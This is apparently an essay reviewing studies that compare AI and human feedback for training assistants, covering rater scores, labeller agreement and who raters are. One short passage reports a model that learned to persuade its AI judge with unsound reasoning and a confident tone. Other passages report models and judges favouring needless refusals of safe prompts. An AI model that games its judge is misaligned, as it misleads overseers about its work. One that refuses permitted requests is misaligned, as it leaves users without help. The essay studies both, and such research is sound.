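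The good-for-humanity model with helpfulness data came close to the constitutional model in harmlessness Elo, even though its feedback model had never labelled a comparison for conventional harm. Kundu and colleagues see this as encouraging evidence that a large model can infer a good deal of ordinary ethics from one broad principle. They may well be right, but the result also suggests that the harmlessness score is not very sensitive to exactly what the feedback model judged, which makes it an imprecise check on those judgements.

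*Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) provides another example of this bluntness. Researchers trained one model on a constitution based on public input and another on a standard constitution, and Surge AI workers made 500 comparisons for each pair of models. Relative to Anthropic's Claude Instant 1.2, the public-input model scored 0 for harmlessness and 6 for helpfulness, while the standard model scored 22 and 8. Only the harmlessness difference was statistically significant, and only just. A 22-point lead means winning about 53% of the time. The two models may behave almost identically, but the crowdworkers might also have missed differences that matter in rarer situations.

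### People and GPT-4 as raters

Changing the rater can also change the scores. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a small language model, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of a method based on human labels. They then had both people and GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, compare the trained model with the original. Because both judged the same models, the difference between their scores can't come from training.

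| Gain over Alpaca-7B | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | +364 points (wins 89%) | +245 points (wins 80%) |
| Harmlessness | +238 points (wins 80%) | +268 points (wins 82%) |

Dai and colleagues describe the two sets of ratings as "almost consistent". This is fair for harmlessness, where the implied win rates differ by only a couple of percentage points. For helpfulness the gap is 119 points, larger than many of the differences researchers use to rank models. People and GPT-4 agreed that the model had improved in both respects, but plots of their ratings would show noticeably different patterns of improvement. Some of the difference may be sampling error, and the scores alone don't show which rater was more accurate.

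The study also handled refusals differently from Anthropic. Workers ranked the same pair of answers separately for helpfulness and for harmlessness. In the paper's example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One answer refuses and mentions the legal risks, and the other complies in an organised way. The refusal ranks higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness. Evasiveness therefore counts against an answer's helpfulness, which makes the harmlessness ranking simpler to interpret.

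Separate questions also seem to be easier to answer. Workers agreed with each other 69% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when Dai and colleagues asked for a single overall preference. Researchers checked a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of those for the separate questions, but less than 80% of those for the combined one. The December rule was less demanding than an overall preference, because workers were supposed to consider evasion only after deciding that both answers were similarly harmless. But workers still had to weigh two qualities in one choice.

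Dai and colleagues also had workers label each answer as safe or unsafe. The share of harmful answers fell from 53% for Alpaca-7B to 2.45% for the final model. Readers can use these figures to estimate how much of a harmlessness score comes from harm rather than from the way raters break ties.

Suppose raters always choose a harmless answer over a harmful one and otherwise choose at random, and suppose the two models' failures are independent. The final model would then win about 75% of comparisons and lead by 194 points, not far from its 238-point lead in the human ratings. If it stopped giving harmful answers, its lead would grow by only 12 points. If its rate of harmful answers stayed at 2.45%, but a style instruction led raters to choose it 70% of the time when both answers were harmless or both were harmful, its lead would grow by about 104 points.

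The independence assumption is crude, since hard prompts tend to be hard for both models, but the general pattern should hold. Once a model is rarely harmful, becoming safer can raise this kind of score only a little, while being more likeable than another safe model can raise it a lot. This was plausibly true of the constitutional models and the helpful-and-harmless RLHF model, if Bai and colleagues were right that the models' answers were similarly harmless.

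### What the comparisons support

Claim 1, that raters like the trained model, is well supported. Thousands of comparisons favoured the constitutional models on harmlessness, and Kundu and colleagues found that a much larger constitutional model also gained in rater comparisons as training went on. But the claim only covers raters working under similar instructions. This condition matters because workers using the April rule might have preferred the helpful-and-harmless RLHF model's refusals to the constitutional model's responses, and the December scores don't show which they would have chosen.

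The best support for claim 2, that the feedback model's judgements were correct, is that reinforcement learning made the constitutional models significantly more harmless than the first-stage model they started from. This comparison avoids most of the problems with the RLHF baseline, because the same pool of workers judged both under the same rule and the first-stage model had learned from revisions that were already rarely evasive. The new information about harm in the second stage came from the AI's labels. The reward also used human helpfulness labels, but they are unlikely to explain the gain, since the model that learned from helpfulness labels alone became more harmful during training.

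The absolute harmfulness score is consistent with the crowdworker comparisons. It fell during training for the constitutional models, with and without chain-of-thought, and it did not reward them for polite explanations. So the AI's labels probably favored less harmful responses to familiar kinds of hostile prompts, and the improvement was not only in tone.

A gain in harmlessness doesn't imply that the AI judge was highly accurate. Random mistakes average out, so with this many comparisons a judge that was right only 60% of the time could still train a good preference model. Training with chain-of-thought labels also worked, even though no label expressed more than 60% confidence. The soothing boilerplate may be a sign that some of the judge's mistakes were systematic. The comparisons also don't show whether the AI judged harm better than people would have under the same rule.

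The December rule further weakens the evidence for claim 3, that the judgements would stay correct where raters can't check. Workers had to decide that two answers were similarly harmless before they could prefer the less evasive one. This is easy for the wifi request, but a worker may see nothing wrong with a detailed answer about drug interactions and choose it over a refusal, as the instruction requires. A detailed answer can contain subtle technical errors that a flat refusal can't, so a rule that favours engagement depends more on raters noticing them.

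## Trials that compare AI feedback with human feedback

Anthropic's constitutional and RLHF models differed in much more than who labelled harm. A cleaner trial would have people and an AI label the same pairs of answers, then train two otherwise identical models on the two sets of labels. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, came close to this design. Its raters liked the two models about equally on two tasks and judged the AI-feedback model more harmless on a third.

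### Google's three tasks

Lee and colleagues compared AI and human feedback on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. For each task, they took an existing set of human comparisons and had PaLM 2 Large, a general-purpose language model, choose between the same answers. They trained one reward model on the human choices and another on the AI's, then used each to train a separate assistant from PaLM 2 Extra-Small, a much smaller model. The dialogue data, including the human harmlessness labels, came from Anthropic's April 2022 study.

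The labeller sometimes favoured whichever answer came first, so the researchers asked it about each pair twice, once in each order, and averaged the results. PaLM 2 Large picked the same position both times for 18% of summary pairs, compared with 56% for PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

Human raters then compared the trained models with each other and with a supervised baseline, which was the small model before any reinforcement learning. Three people judged each item, and on the first two tasks they ranked the answers without ties. Because the trained models wrote longer summaries than the baseline, and raters often prefer longer answers, Lee and colleagues also estimated the results for answers of equal length.

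| Measure | Result | Adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries: AI feedback beats baseline | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries: human feedback beats baseline | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries: AI feedback beats human feedback | 50% | 47% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback beats baseline | 63% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: human feedback beats baseline | 64% | 61% |
| Helpful dialogue: AI feedback beats human feedback | 52% | 50% |
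| Harmless answers: baseline | 64% | 64% |
| Harmless answers: human feedback | 76% | 78% |
| Harmless answers: AI feedback | 88% | 91% |

On summaries and helpful dialogue, the differences between AI and human feedback were not statistically significant. On harmlessness, the AI-feedback model's lead was.

For harmlessness, raters labelled each answer on its own as harmless or harmful. Lee and colleagues chose this method because many answers were equally safe and therefore hard to rank. It also avoids the tie-breaking that complicates Anthropic's December scores. The model trained with AI feedback gave harmful answers 12% of the time, compared with 24% for the model trained with human feedback. If raters had instead compared pairs and chosen at random between equally safe answers, this improvement would have looked smaller, with a win rate of about 56%, or a lead of 42 Elo points.

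However, the trial didn't measure the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness. Each task had its own models, and nobody rated the helpfulness of the models trained to be harmless, so a model could have reached 88% by giving nearly useless answers. It also means there is no joint frontier to compare with Anthropic's.

### The 70% puzzle

PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human harmlessness labels only about 70% of the time (72.1% with the best prompt). A reward model trained on PaLM 2's labels matched 69.7% of a fresh set of human labels, compared with 72.1% for one trained on human labels. Yet raters judged the assistant trained on PaLM 2's labels to be safer than the one trained on human labels.

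An obvious explanation is that the human labels were noisy. Suppose that in each pair one answer really is less harmful, that people pick it with probability $q$ and the AI with probability $a$, and that their mistakes are independent. Then

$$\text{agreement} = qa + (1-q)(1-a)$$

The formula is symmetric, so a modest agreement rate doesn't show which of the two is making the mistakes. In the *Safe RLHF* study, workers agreed with each other about safety 66.5% of the time, so under the same assumptions each was right about 79% of the time. If Anthropic's workers were equally reliable, 72.1% agreement would make PaLM 2 Large right about 88% of the time, though shared mistakes would lower that figure. This estimate is a guess, and it is hard to improve because most major RLHF papers don't report how often their annotators agreed, according to a review cited in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits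 of Human Feedback* (2026).

Noise alone doesn't solve the puzzle, though. Random errors in the fresh human labels would lower the measured accuracy of both reward models without changing which one scored higher. Under the same assumptions, the model trained on human labels would be right about 88% of the time and the one trained on AI labels about 84%, so human feedback should have done slightly better if noise were the only cause.

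The original annotators and the later raters seem more likely to have been answering different questions. Anthropic's workers had to choose even when both answers were safe or equally bad, and those choices presumably reflected tone or something else. A reward model trained on them can learn those preferences, which helps it predict other workers' choices but does nothing to reduce harm. Google asked the AI specifically which answer was more harmful, and its raters gave a yes-or-no verdict on harm. If 40% of the pairs (an invented figure) had no real difference in harm, and the AI and the workers agreed on half of those by chance, they must have agreed on about 87% of the rest.

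Agreement tends to be higher when the question is about a single answer. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a test of models that handle images as well as text, GPT-4o's labels for individual answers matched the majority vote of human annotators about 92% of the time on average. That comparison used a newer model, and majority votes are less noisy than single opinions, so the form of the question probably explains only part of the difference.

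The AI-feedback model may also have scored well by refusing more often, which the labelling prompt might have encouraged. In one of the prompt's two worked examples, a user asks how to embezzle money. One answer deflects with "I'm afraid that's not how it works, can you explain more?" and the other explains how to falsify accounts. The prompt correctly marks the explanation as more harmful, but the example's only alternative to compliance is the deflection.

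Anthropic's April labels also favoured refusals, so this explanation only works if the AI's labels favoured them even more. Lee and colleagues don't report refusal rates, and adjusting for length doesn't test the explanation, because a refusal can be any length. Helpfulness ratings for the two harmless models would largely settle the matter. Until someone collects them, the 88% is good evidence that AI labels can reduce harmful answers, but much weaker evidence that the AI understood harm better than the workers did.

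Another reason for caution about inferring the labeller's quality from raters' choices is that a labeller that agrees much less often with human labels can produce a model that raters like about as much. In a separate run on summaries, Lee and colleagues replaced the large labeller with Extra-Small, which lowered agreement with human labels from 78.0% to 62.7%. The resulting model beat the baseline 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained with the large labeller. After adjustment for length, both figures were 59%.

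In another run, however, a small improvement in the labeller's agreement seemed to matter a lot. A more detailed prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the resulting summaries 59% of the time. Yet the reward model behind the preferred summaries was less accurate on fresh human labels, at 74.2% against 77.9% for the other. Lee and colleagues conclude that a reward model's accuracy may not reflect how useful it is in training. That's fair, but it also makes it difficult to infer from raters' preference for an assistant that the judge used to train it was reliable.

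### Higher preference, lower satisfaction

Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, found that AI feedback made a model's answers more popular but less often satisfactory in a trial at the Chinese company Tencent. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model on preferences from GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. About 20 outside annotators judged answers to 240 Chinese prompts in 12 categories without knowing which model had written them. The annotators chose the better of two answers and also marked each answer as satisfactory or not. A satisfactory answer had to be honest, harmless and useful.

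| Model | Preference win ratio against the starting model | Satisfactory answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 62.92% |
| Basic AI feedback, early | 51.45% | 62.50% |
| Basic AI feedback, middle | 58.13% | 58.33% |
| Basic AI feedback, late | 54.37% | 54.58% |
| HRLAIF, with correct answers supplied | 56.87% | 65.00% |

Between the early and middle stages of basic training, the model became more popular while its satisfaction rate fell. From the starting model to the middle stage, satisfaction fell by only 11 answers out of 240, which could partly be chance. But it kept falling after that, and the model's average on four standard benchmarks dropped from 47.26 to 39.42 over the first 360 training steps.

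Li and colleagues attribute the preference gains mainly to style. When someone asked for the total cost of a $25 haircut with a 15% tip, the starting model correctly answered $28.75. The trained model gave the same total but showed the calculation, and won the comparison. The extra material was a harmless improvement there, but it made the answer worse when a user asked for the next line of a classical Chinese poem. The starting model supplied the line. The trained model quoted a longer passage and added an inaccurate commentary on the poem, so the annotators marked its answer unsatisfactory.

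The labeller's mistakes explain why training didn't discourage this. When human evaluators checked samples of its choices, they agreed with 78% on open-ended questions, but only 56% on mathematics and 48% on multiple-choice questions, the last being about the rate expected by chance. GPT-3.5 tended to give higher scores to detailed and attractive answers even when they were wrong.

For their improved method, Li and colleagues gave the labeller the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions and had it check the final result before judging the reasoning. Its accuracy rose to about 80% on both, and the trained model's satisfaction rate rose above the starting model's. Despite the more accurate labels, the new method did not improve the model's score on a benchmark of school mathematics. The method also requires somebody to know the answers, so it supports better labelling on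 checkable questions but not oversight beyond what people can check.

This trial had no human-feedback model, so it doesn't show that people would have labelled the answers better. It does show that the same annotators can reach opposite conclusions about the same training when asked two different questions. Safety was less of a problem. The share of satisfactory answers to the 20 safety prompts rose from 90% to 95%, a difference of only one answer.

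*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports a more recent example. A model in ordinary AI-feedback training learned to persuade its judge with unsound shortcuts and a confident tone, even when its final answer was wrong.

### When the overseer could write the answer

A large model that labels a small model's answers could usually have written better ones itself, so it is hard to know how much of the small model's improvement comes from the large model's judgement. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) tested the alternative of training small models to imitate the large model's answers.

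In the usual open-source method, a model first learns to imitate answers from GPT-3.5 and then trains on preferences from the stronger GPT-4. Sharma and colleagues used GPT-3.5 answers to 10% of their prompts for the first step and GPT-4's preferences on the other 90% for the second. In many cases, the second step raised the win rate against an older OpenAI model by more than 10 percentage points. But when they skipped the preferences and fine-tuned the same base models on GPT-4's own answers, the results were as good or better. Results were similar with Claude in place of GPT-4. When GPT-4 also supplied the answers for the first step, training on its preferences added little or nothing.

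GPT-4 or Claude, rather than human raters, judged the final answers. The judge was always the model that had supplied the preferences, and it used the same prompt. This could favour the models trained on those preferences, which makes it more striking that models trained by imitation did about as well. The results also show only what GPT-4 and Claude preferred, which may differ from what people would have chosen.

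Sharma and colleagues suggest that preference training can only reinforce good answers that the student model already sometimes produces. They illustrate this with a simulation of 100 possible answers of known quality. The teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and the student's around the 40th. Preference training improves the student, but the student rarely produces the best answers, so it ends up worse than a model that copies the teacher. If the student sometimes produced answers above the 80th percentile, preference training could make it better than the teacher.

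Scalable oversight concerns that last case. An overseer less capable than the model it oversees can't supply better answers for the model to imitate, so any improvement has to come from the overseer's judgement. When a strong model labels a weak one's answers, a good result may only show that the strong model's abilities have passed indirectly to the weak one. In that case, the oversight doesn't deserve full credit for the gain.

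This concern applies to Lee and colleagues' main results too, since the labeller was much larger than the model it trained. It affects how to interpret the gains over the baseline, but not the comparison between AI and human labels, where both models started from the same place. Their run with a labeller the same size as the trained model partly eases the concern. They also had Extra-Small score its own answers to helpfulness prompts from 1 to 10 during training, with no separate reward model. Raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 66% of the time, even though the starting model was also the labeller.

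So AI feedback can work without a stronger teacher model, at least when the goal is answers that people prefer. But Lee and colleagues didn't run these checks for harmlessness, and nobody tried fine-tuning the small model on PaLM 2 Large's own answers to hostile prompts, which might also have reached 88%.

The stronger-teacher problem applies less to Constitutional AI, because the assistant had already been trained to imitate revisions of its own answers before training on the AI's preferences improved it further.

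Sharma and colleagues also warn against extending their finding to human feedback. People often find it easier to recognise a detailed, well-informed answer than to write one, so a model can learn things from their preferences that it wouldn't learn from their written examples. For a language model, writing such an answer may be easier and cheaper than recognising one.

### Constitutional AI on small models

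Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, repeated both stages of Constitutional AI with Llama 3-8B, an open model from Meta with less than a sixth as many parameters as Anthropic's largest. GPT-4o provided the feedback, and the final training used about 5,000 of its choices.

The success rate of attacks fell from 71% to 42%, while the score on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation, fell from 6.05 to 5.46, with most of the loss in the second turn. The trained model also repeatedly wished the user a great day, which Zhang traced to repeated emojis in the revisions it had learned from. These are benchmark scores, and the study includes no human ratings or human-feedback model for comparison. It replicates the direction of Anthropic's harmlessness result, but helpfulness fell noticeably and the judge was a much stronger outside model.

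In one of Zhang's examples, the judge, GPT-4o, also favours evasion. A user asks about the most effective bank robbers in history. One answer declines, saying it would take an immense amount of research, and the other warns that bank robbery is serious and that its successes are nothing to celebrate. GPT-4o chose the refusal as less harmful. Workers following Anthropic's December rule might well have chosen the other answer.

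Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, tested only the critique and revision steps, without any training, on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They first disabled the models' tendency to refuse, then gave the models 90 harmful prompts. The two Llama-based models greatly reduced the harm in their answers. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 often failed to notice the harm in theirs, and some critiques recommended ways to improve a harmful answer.

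Qwen2.5 could still identify harm fairly well in a multiple-choice test, but when asked whether an action was wrong, it almost always answered no. Disabling refusals had probably damaged the model, so these results don't fairly represent the ordinary version. They still suggest that a good score on one test of moral knowledge doesn't guarantee good critiques.

Small models can also be poor judges of preferences. *RLCD* (2023) reports that a 7-billion-parameter preference model trained on AI feedback agreed with human labels on 60.6% of helpfulness pairs but only 35.6% of harmlessness pairs. Guessing would have given 50%, so on harmlessness the model disagreed with the human labels more often than chance. Its preferences were weak, however, and it gave the answer people had chosen an average probability of 49.2%.

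The wording of the principles matters too. *C3AI* (Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used Llama-3-8B as a judge, applying 185 principles to 1,800 conversations with known preferred answers. The judge's choices matched those preferences more closely with positive wording ("most reliable") than with negative wording ("least unreliable"). But after training, models followed negatively worded principles better. A developer who picked principles only by how well the judge agreed with people could therefore choose ones that the trained model follows less well.

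### Newer trials with human raters

Recent studies often use an AI to rate their models and ask people to check a small sample. In *SHARD* (2026), three Amazon Mechanical Turk workers compared each of 50 pairs of answers, and the AI judge, Gemma 4 31B, agreed with their majority on helpfulness 76% of the time. That is fairly good agreement when ties are allowed, but an AI judge and a group of people could easily still rank similar models differently.

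*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, without telling raters which was which. A majority of the human raters, who were not experts, preferred the trained model in 50.7% of cases and the original in 8.7%. A majority of four AI judges preferred the trained model in 63.3% and the original in 13.3%. Both groups favored the trained model, but which group favored it more depends on how ties are counted, because the AI judges had fewer of them. If ties count as half a win, the trained model's win rate is 71% with people and 75% with the AI judges. If ties are excluded, it is 85% with people and 83% with the AI judges.

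Of the newer trials, *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) is the closest to Google's. It replaced the original labels on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with labels from a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. In a small blind test, people preferred the model trained on the classifier's labels to the one trained on 50,000 original labels when both were trained with one method. They preferred the model trained on the original labels when the method was one more sensitive to labelling errors. Both methods used the same two sets of labels, so raters' preferences can reverse without any change in the quality of the feedback.

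## Who the raters were and what authority their preferences carry

Several of these trials rely on the same human feedback, the comparisons Anthropic collected for its April 2022 study. Those comparisons supplied the harmlessness labels for Constitutional AI's RLHF baseline and the data for both of Google's dialogue tasks. When researchers report that AI feedback matched or beat human feedback, the human feedback often came from this one workforce. The significance of that result depends partly on who these workers were and why anyone should defer to their preferences.

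### The April 2022 workforce

Bai, Jones and colleagues first invited US workers on MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to chat with their models. About 20 of these workers produced roughly 80% of the early data. The researchers reviewed their conversations, mainly for sophistication and variety, and chose which ones to keep for the rest of the project. They also hired contractors on Upwork, a freelancing site, after a similarly light check.

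The researchers guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the AI would also be good judges of its answers. They banned a few workers whose data was very poor, but didn't otherwise filter workers by the quality of their choices. They also let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that data from a diverse crowd would be about as useful as a smaller, carefully checked dataset.

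Twenty people aren't a very diverse group. Suppose a model's win rate varies from worker to worker with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points (an invented figure), and 20 workers contribute equally. Their average will typically differ from the average of the population they came from by about 2.2 points, or 16 Elo points if the models are evenly matched. Collecting more comparisons from the same 20 people wouldn't reduce this error.

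The researchers labelled about 320 of the comparisons themselves and agreed with the workers about 63% of the time, a rate the researchers called poor compared with similar projects. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. If both groups were looking for the same correct answer, were equally good at finding it and made independent mistakes, each was right about 75% of the time. If the researchers were instead right 90% of the time, the workers were right about 66% of the time.

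The largest preference model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the workers did, although it had learned from the workers' choices. This is probably because training averages over many choices. One careless choice has little influence on a model that has learned from tens of thousands of others, so the model can end up closer to the workers' shared standard than a typical worker is. If the researchers were right 75% of the time and the model 80%, they would agree in about 65% of cases. But averaging doesn't remove mistakes that most of the workers made.

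Google's AI labeller agreed with this dataset's harmlessness labels 72% of the time, more often than Anthropic's researchers did. The samples differed, and Bai, Jones and colleagues suspected that theirs was unrepresentative because the preference model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. Even so, agreement with these labels seems an odd measure of how well an AI judges harm, since the people who commissioned the labels would have scored poorly on it.

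### What the harmlessness data contained

Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the published dataset, which by then had more than 1,000 citations and had been used to train more than 200 models. They read 400 conversations from the harmlessness portion to develop categories, then sorted a random sample of about 4,200 by hand. In each case they looked at the answer the worker had treated as less harmful.

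| Preferred answer | Share | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 11.8% | Declines for safety reasons, or explains what is wrong with the request |
| Unhelpful | 44.5% | Nonsense, a repeated question, or a failure to understand |
| Harmful | 43.7% | Goes along with the request, or insults a minority group |

Workers had only two answers to choose from, and in the table's third category they had presumably picked the less bad one, so the table doesn't show that they chose badly 88% of the time. A preference model can learn something from that choice, but it is rarely trained on a good answer. Both answers were probably harmful in some 44% of pairs, which also helps explain why Google's AI labeller and the workers disagreed so often.

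Leaving workers to define harm also had odd results. Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the workers' provocations into ten topics, including theft, racist language and violence, and found that one of the ten was irrelevant. One worker asked whether time only flows forward, and another asked what the model would write if it were eating alphabet soup. These conversations have the same weight in the dataset as ones about violent crime.

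The auditors trained three small, older models with no previous safety training to see what models learn from such data. Models trained only on the helpfulness portion refused almost nothing. Those trained on the full dataset refused 44% to 63% of unsafe test prompts, but also 16% to 34% of safe ones. Many of their refusals were apologies for not understanding the question, much like the answers in the unhelpful category.

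Refusal rates also varied with the group a prompt mentioned. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness data, while "old" and "young" appeared more often in the helpfulness data. When the auditors swapped different groups into test prompts about discrimination, one model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans, but only 20% of those that mentioned older people. The model had apparently learned to treat mentions of some groups as a sign of danger.

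Removing every comparison whose prompt named a group made two of the three models refuse safe prompts less often. But all three also refused unsafe prompts less often, so some of the improvement may have come from having less safety data.

These effects may be larger than those in Anthropic's own models, because Chehbouni and colleagues first fine-tuned each model to imitate the preferred answers, including the harmful and garbled ones in the harmlessness portion, and then trained it on the comparisons. Anthropic used the comparisons to train a preference model and didn't have its assistant copy the answers. The audit is still a good reason to treat the human-feedback baseline as weak. The people who labeled the harmlessness data seldom had a good answer to choose, so a model's beating that baseline on harmlessness is little evidence of how well people would judge under better conditions.

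### Differences between groups of raters

Even a better-designed task would record only the judgement of the raters recruited for it. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes a case in which a language model suggested tea for a cough. College-educated raters labelled the answer unsafe, apparently because it could pass for medical advice, while raters with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. The study doesn't claim that education caused the difference, but a developer who recruited from only one of these groups would get a label that the other group disagreed with.

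Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured such differences more systematically. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to each rate five answers to gender-related questions, scoring toxicity, helpfulness and three other qualities from 1 to 5. Men rated the answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives gave higher ratings for emotional awareness than liberals did. Politics and ethnicity had no significant effect on ratings of toxicity.

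People within each group also disagreed a great deal. Agreement on toxicity ratings within the groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Recruiting equal numbers of men and women would therefore balance one source of disagreement, but most of the disagreement would remain.

Ali and colleagues trained seven language models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings gave less toxic answers than models trained on men's, but the difference was about a seventh as large as the reduction in toxicity from training on everyone's ratings. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers, and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

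How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than replacing the ratings with a majority vote. Using only unanimous ratings worked worst, but raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, so this method had few left to train on. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all. This suggests that minority ratings contained useful information about how toxic an answer was, which a majority vote discarded.

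Comparisons can also hide disagreement when the answers are too similar. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the responses of 21 leading language models. If both answers in a comparison are cautious and moderately liberal, a religious conservative and a secular progressive may choose the same one because it is better written. Their votes would look like agreement about values, although neither answer reflected the values they disagree about.

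### Principles written by the public

One response to these differences is to let a broader public choose the principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in the experiment behind *Collective Constitutional AI*. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who hadn't heard of generative AI. Participants proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals.

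A simple majority wasn't enough for a rule to get in. The researchers' software sorted participants into two opinion groups, A and B, according to how they voted. It then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the estimated shares of the two groups that agreed with it:

$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

The effective cut-off was 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other would score 0.72 and just miss it. A statement with 95% and 30% support would score about 0.29, however large the first group was. Participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the constitution included neither answer.

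About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched ones in Anthropic's own. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the human helpfulness labels.

The rater scores were nearly equal. The paper calls the standard model's 22-point lead on harmlessness only just significant, while Anthropic's October 2023 post about the experiment reports no significant differences. The post's description seems safer, because the lead has a standard error of about 13 points, even counting indirect comparisons through Claude Instant 1.2, the third model tested.

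The models did differ in other tests. The public model was less biased in all nine categories of a test that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer it. The improvement was small, though especially noticeable for disability, and it did not show up in the rater scores. Asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

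*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is more optimistic about the equal scores.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* argues that when a model trained on the public's principles performs as well as the developer's, this points towards a more democratic way of building AI, but it also notes that the process is a kind of majority rule. Equal scores suggest that raters saw little loss in quality from using the public's principles. They don't show that the model followed those principles, which the researchers had no direct way to measure.

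There are more mundane explanations for the tie. The two constitutions overlapped, and the feedback model applied both to the same set of prompts. Anthropic later said that using the same prompts was probably a mistake, because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to any of them. For example, a principle about accommodating disabled people has little effect if no training conversation mentions a disability.

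The people who scored the models did not write the rules. Nobody asked the 1,002 participants who wrote them whether the finished model behaved as they had intended. On a survey of political opinions, that model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group than the standard model's. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion, which may be what people who voted for impartiality wanted.

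### What a rating is for

The raters' role determines whether any of this counts against the scores. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to look at. They may provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority, so that their choice gives the developer a reason to act even if the developer disagrees.

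OpenAI's researchers took the first approach with InstructGPT, an early assistant trained with human feedback. They wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", and counted it against applicants if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's 63% would fall short of that standard, but Coyne classes the April 2022 study as one that treated preferences as evidence, because Anthropic chose workers for their apparent thoughtfulness and hoped to benefit from the "wisdom of the crowd".

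The same agreement rate means something different in each role:

| What raters supply | What 63% agreement with the researchers suggests | Who should do the rating |
|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgement | The raters are doing the job badly | People who choose as the designers would |
| Evidence about facts | Somebody is often wrong | People with relevant knowledge |
| Evidence about a community's views | Little, since the researchers aren't the community | A representative sample |
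| Authority | Little, since raters are free to disagree | A representative group whose decisions the developer has agreed to respect |

Rater agreement is a poor substitute for knowing the correct dose of a drug. But if the question is whether a joke offends a particular community, ratings from a representative sample of that community measure the answer almost directly, and it would make little sense to ask whether the raters were right.

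Many answers raise both kinds of question. Whether tea is dangerous for someone with a cough is a medical question, which a rater's education might help answer. Whether a chatbot should offer home remedies without telling people to see a doctor is partly a choice about how cautious it should be. A single label of "unsafe" doesn't show which question the rater was answering. Coyne recommends separating such questions and using different raters and instructions for each. This would be more expensive but would make the scores much easier to interpret.

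The authority reading is the most favourable to rater scores because it makes the raters' approval valuable in itself, but it is hard to apply to Anthropic's workers. Coyne argues that a group of raters could have authority if it were randomly chosen or otherwise representative, and if the developer had agreed to be bound by its choices. Twenty prolific MTurk workers, selected for their writing, don't meet the first condition, and there is no sign that Anthropic meant to be bound by what they chose. Bai, Jones and colleagues themselves wrote that researchers alone shouldn't decide how AI should behave, and suggested that an independent organisation might one day collect preferences on behalf of a wider group.

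By December 2022, Anthropic was also telling raters how to treat evasive answers, which brought their task closer to applying the designers' judgement. This is a legitimate use of raters, but if a company tells people what to prefer and then reports that they preferred its model, readers may mistake the company's standard for the raters' independent judgement. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution and warns that it can make responsibility appear to shift from the developer to the raters.

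In Constitutional AI, the designers choose the principles, and the feedback model determines how they apply, drawing on what people have written about words like "harmful". Coyne sees the collective version as a mix of authority and evidence because the public chooses the principles and the AI interprets them. The people who chose the principles would be natural judges of whether the AI interpreted them correctly. A general preference score from other people checks this much less directly.

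### The objection from moral change

Even a representative group of raters could be wrong about what is harmful. In the 1950s, a large majority of Americans disapproved of marriage between black and white people. An assistant trained on their preferences might have earned a high harmlessness score for discouraging such marriages. Present-day raters presumably have some moral blind spots too, and their ratings can't reveal them.

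A sample answer in the April 2022 paper shows how closely a model can follow current opinion. When a user asks whether two men should be allowed to marry, the assistant says that it has no personal opinion, that same-sex marriage is legal in the United States, and that most Americans now support it. A few decades earlier, an assistant trained to answer this way would have said that most Americans opposed it.

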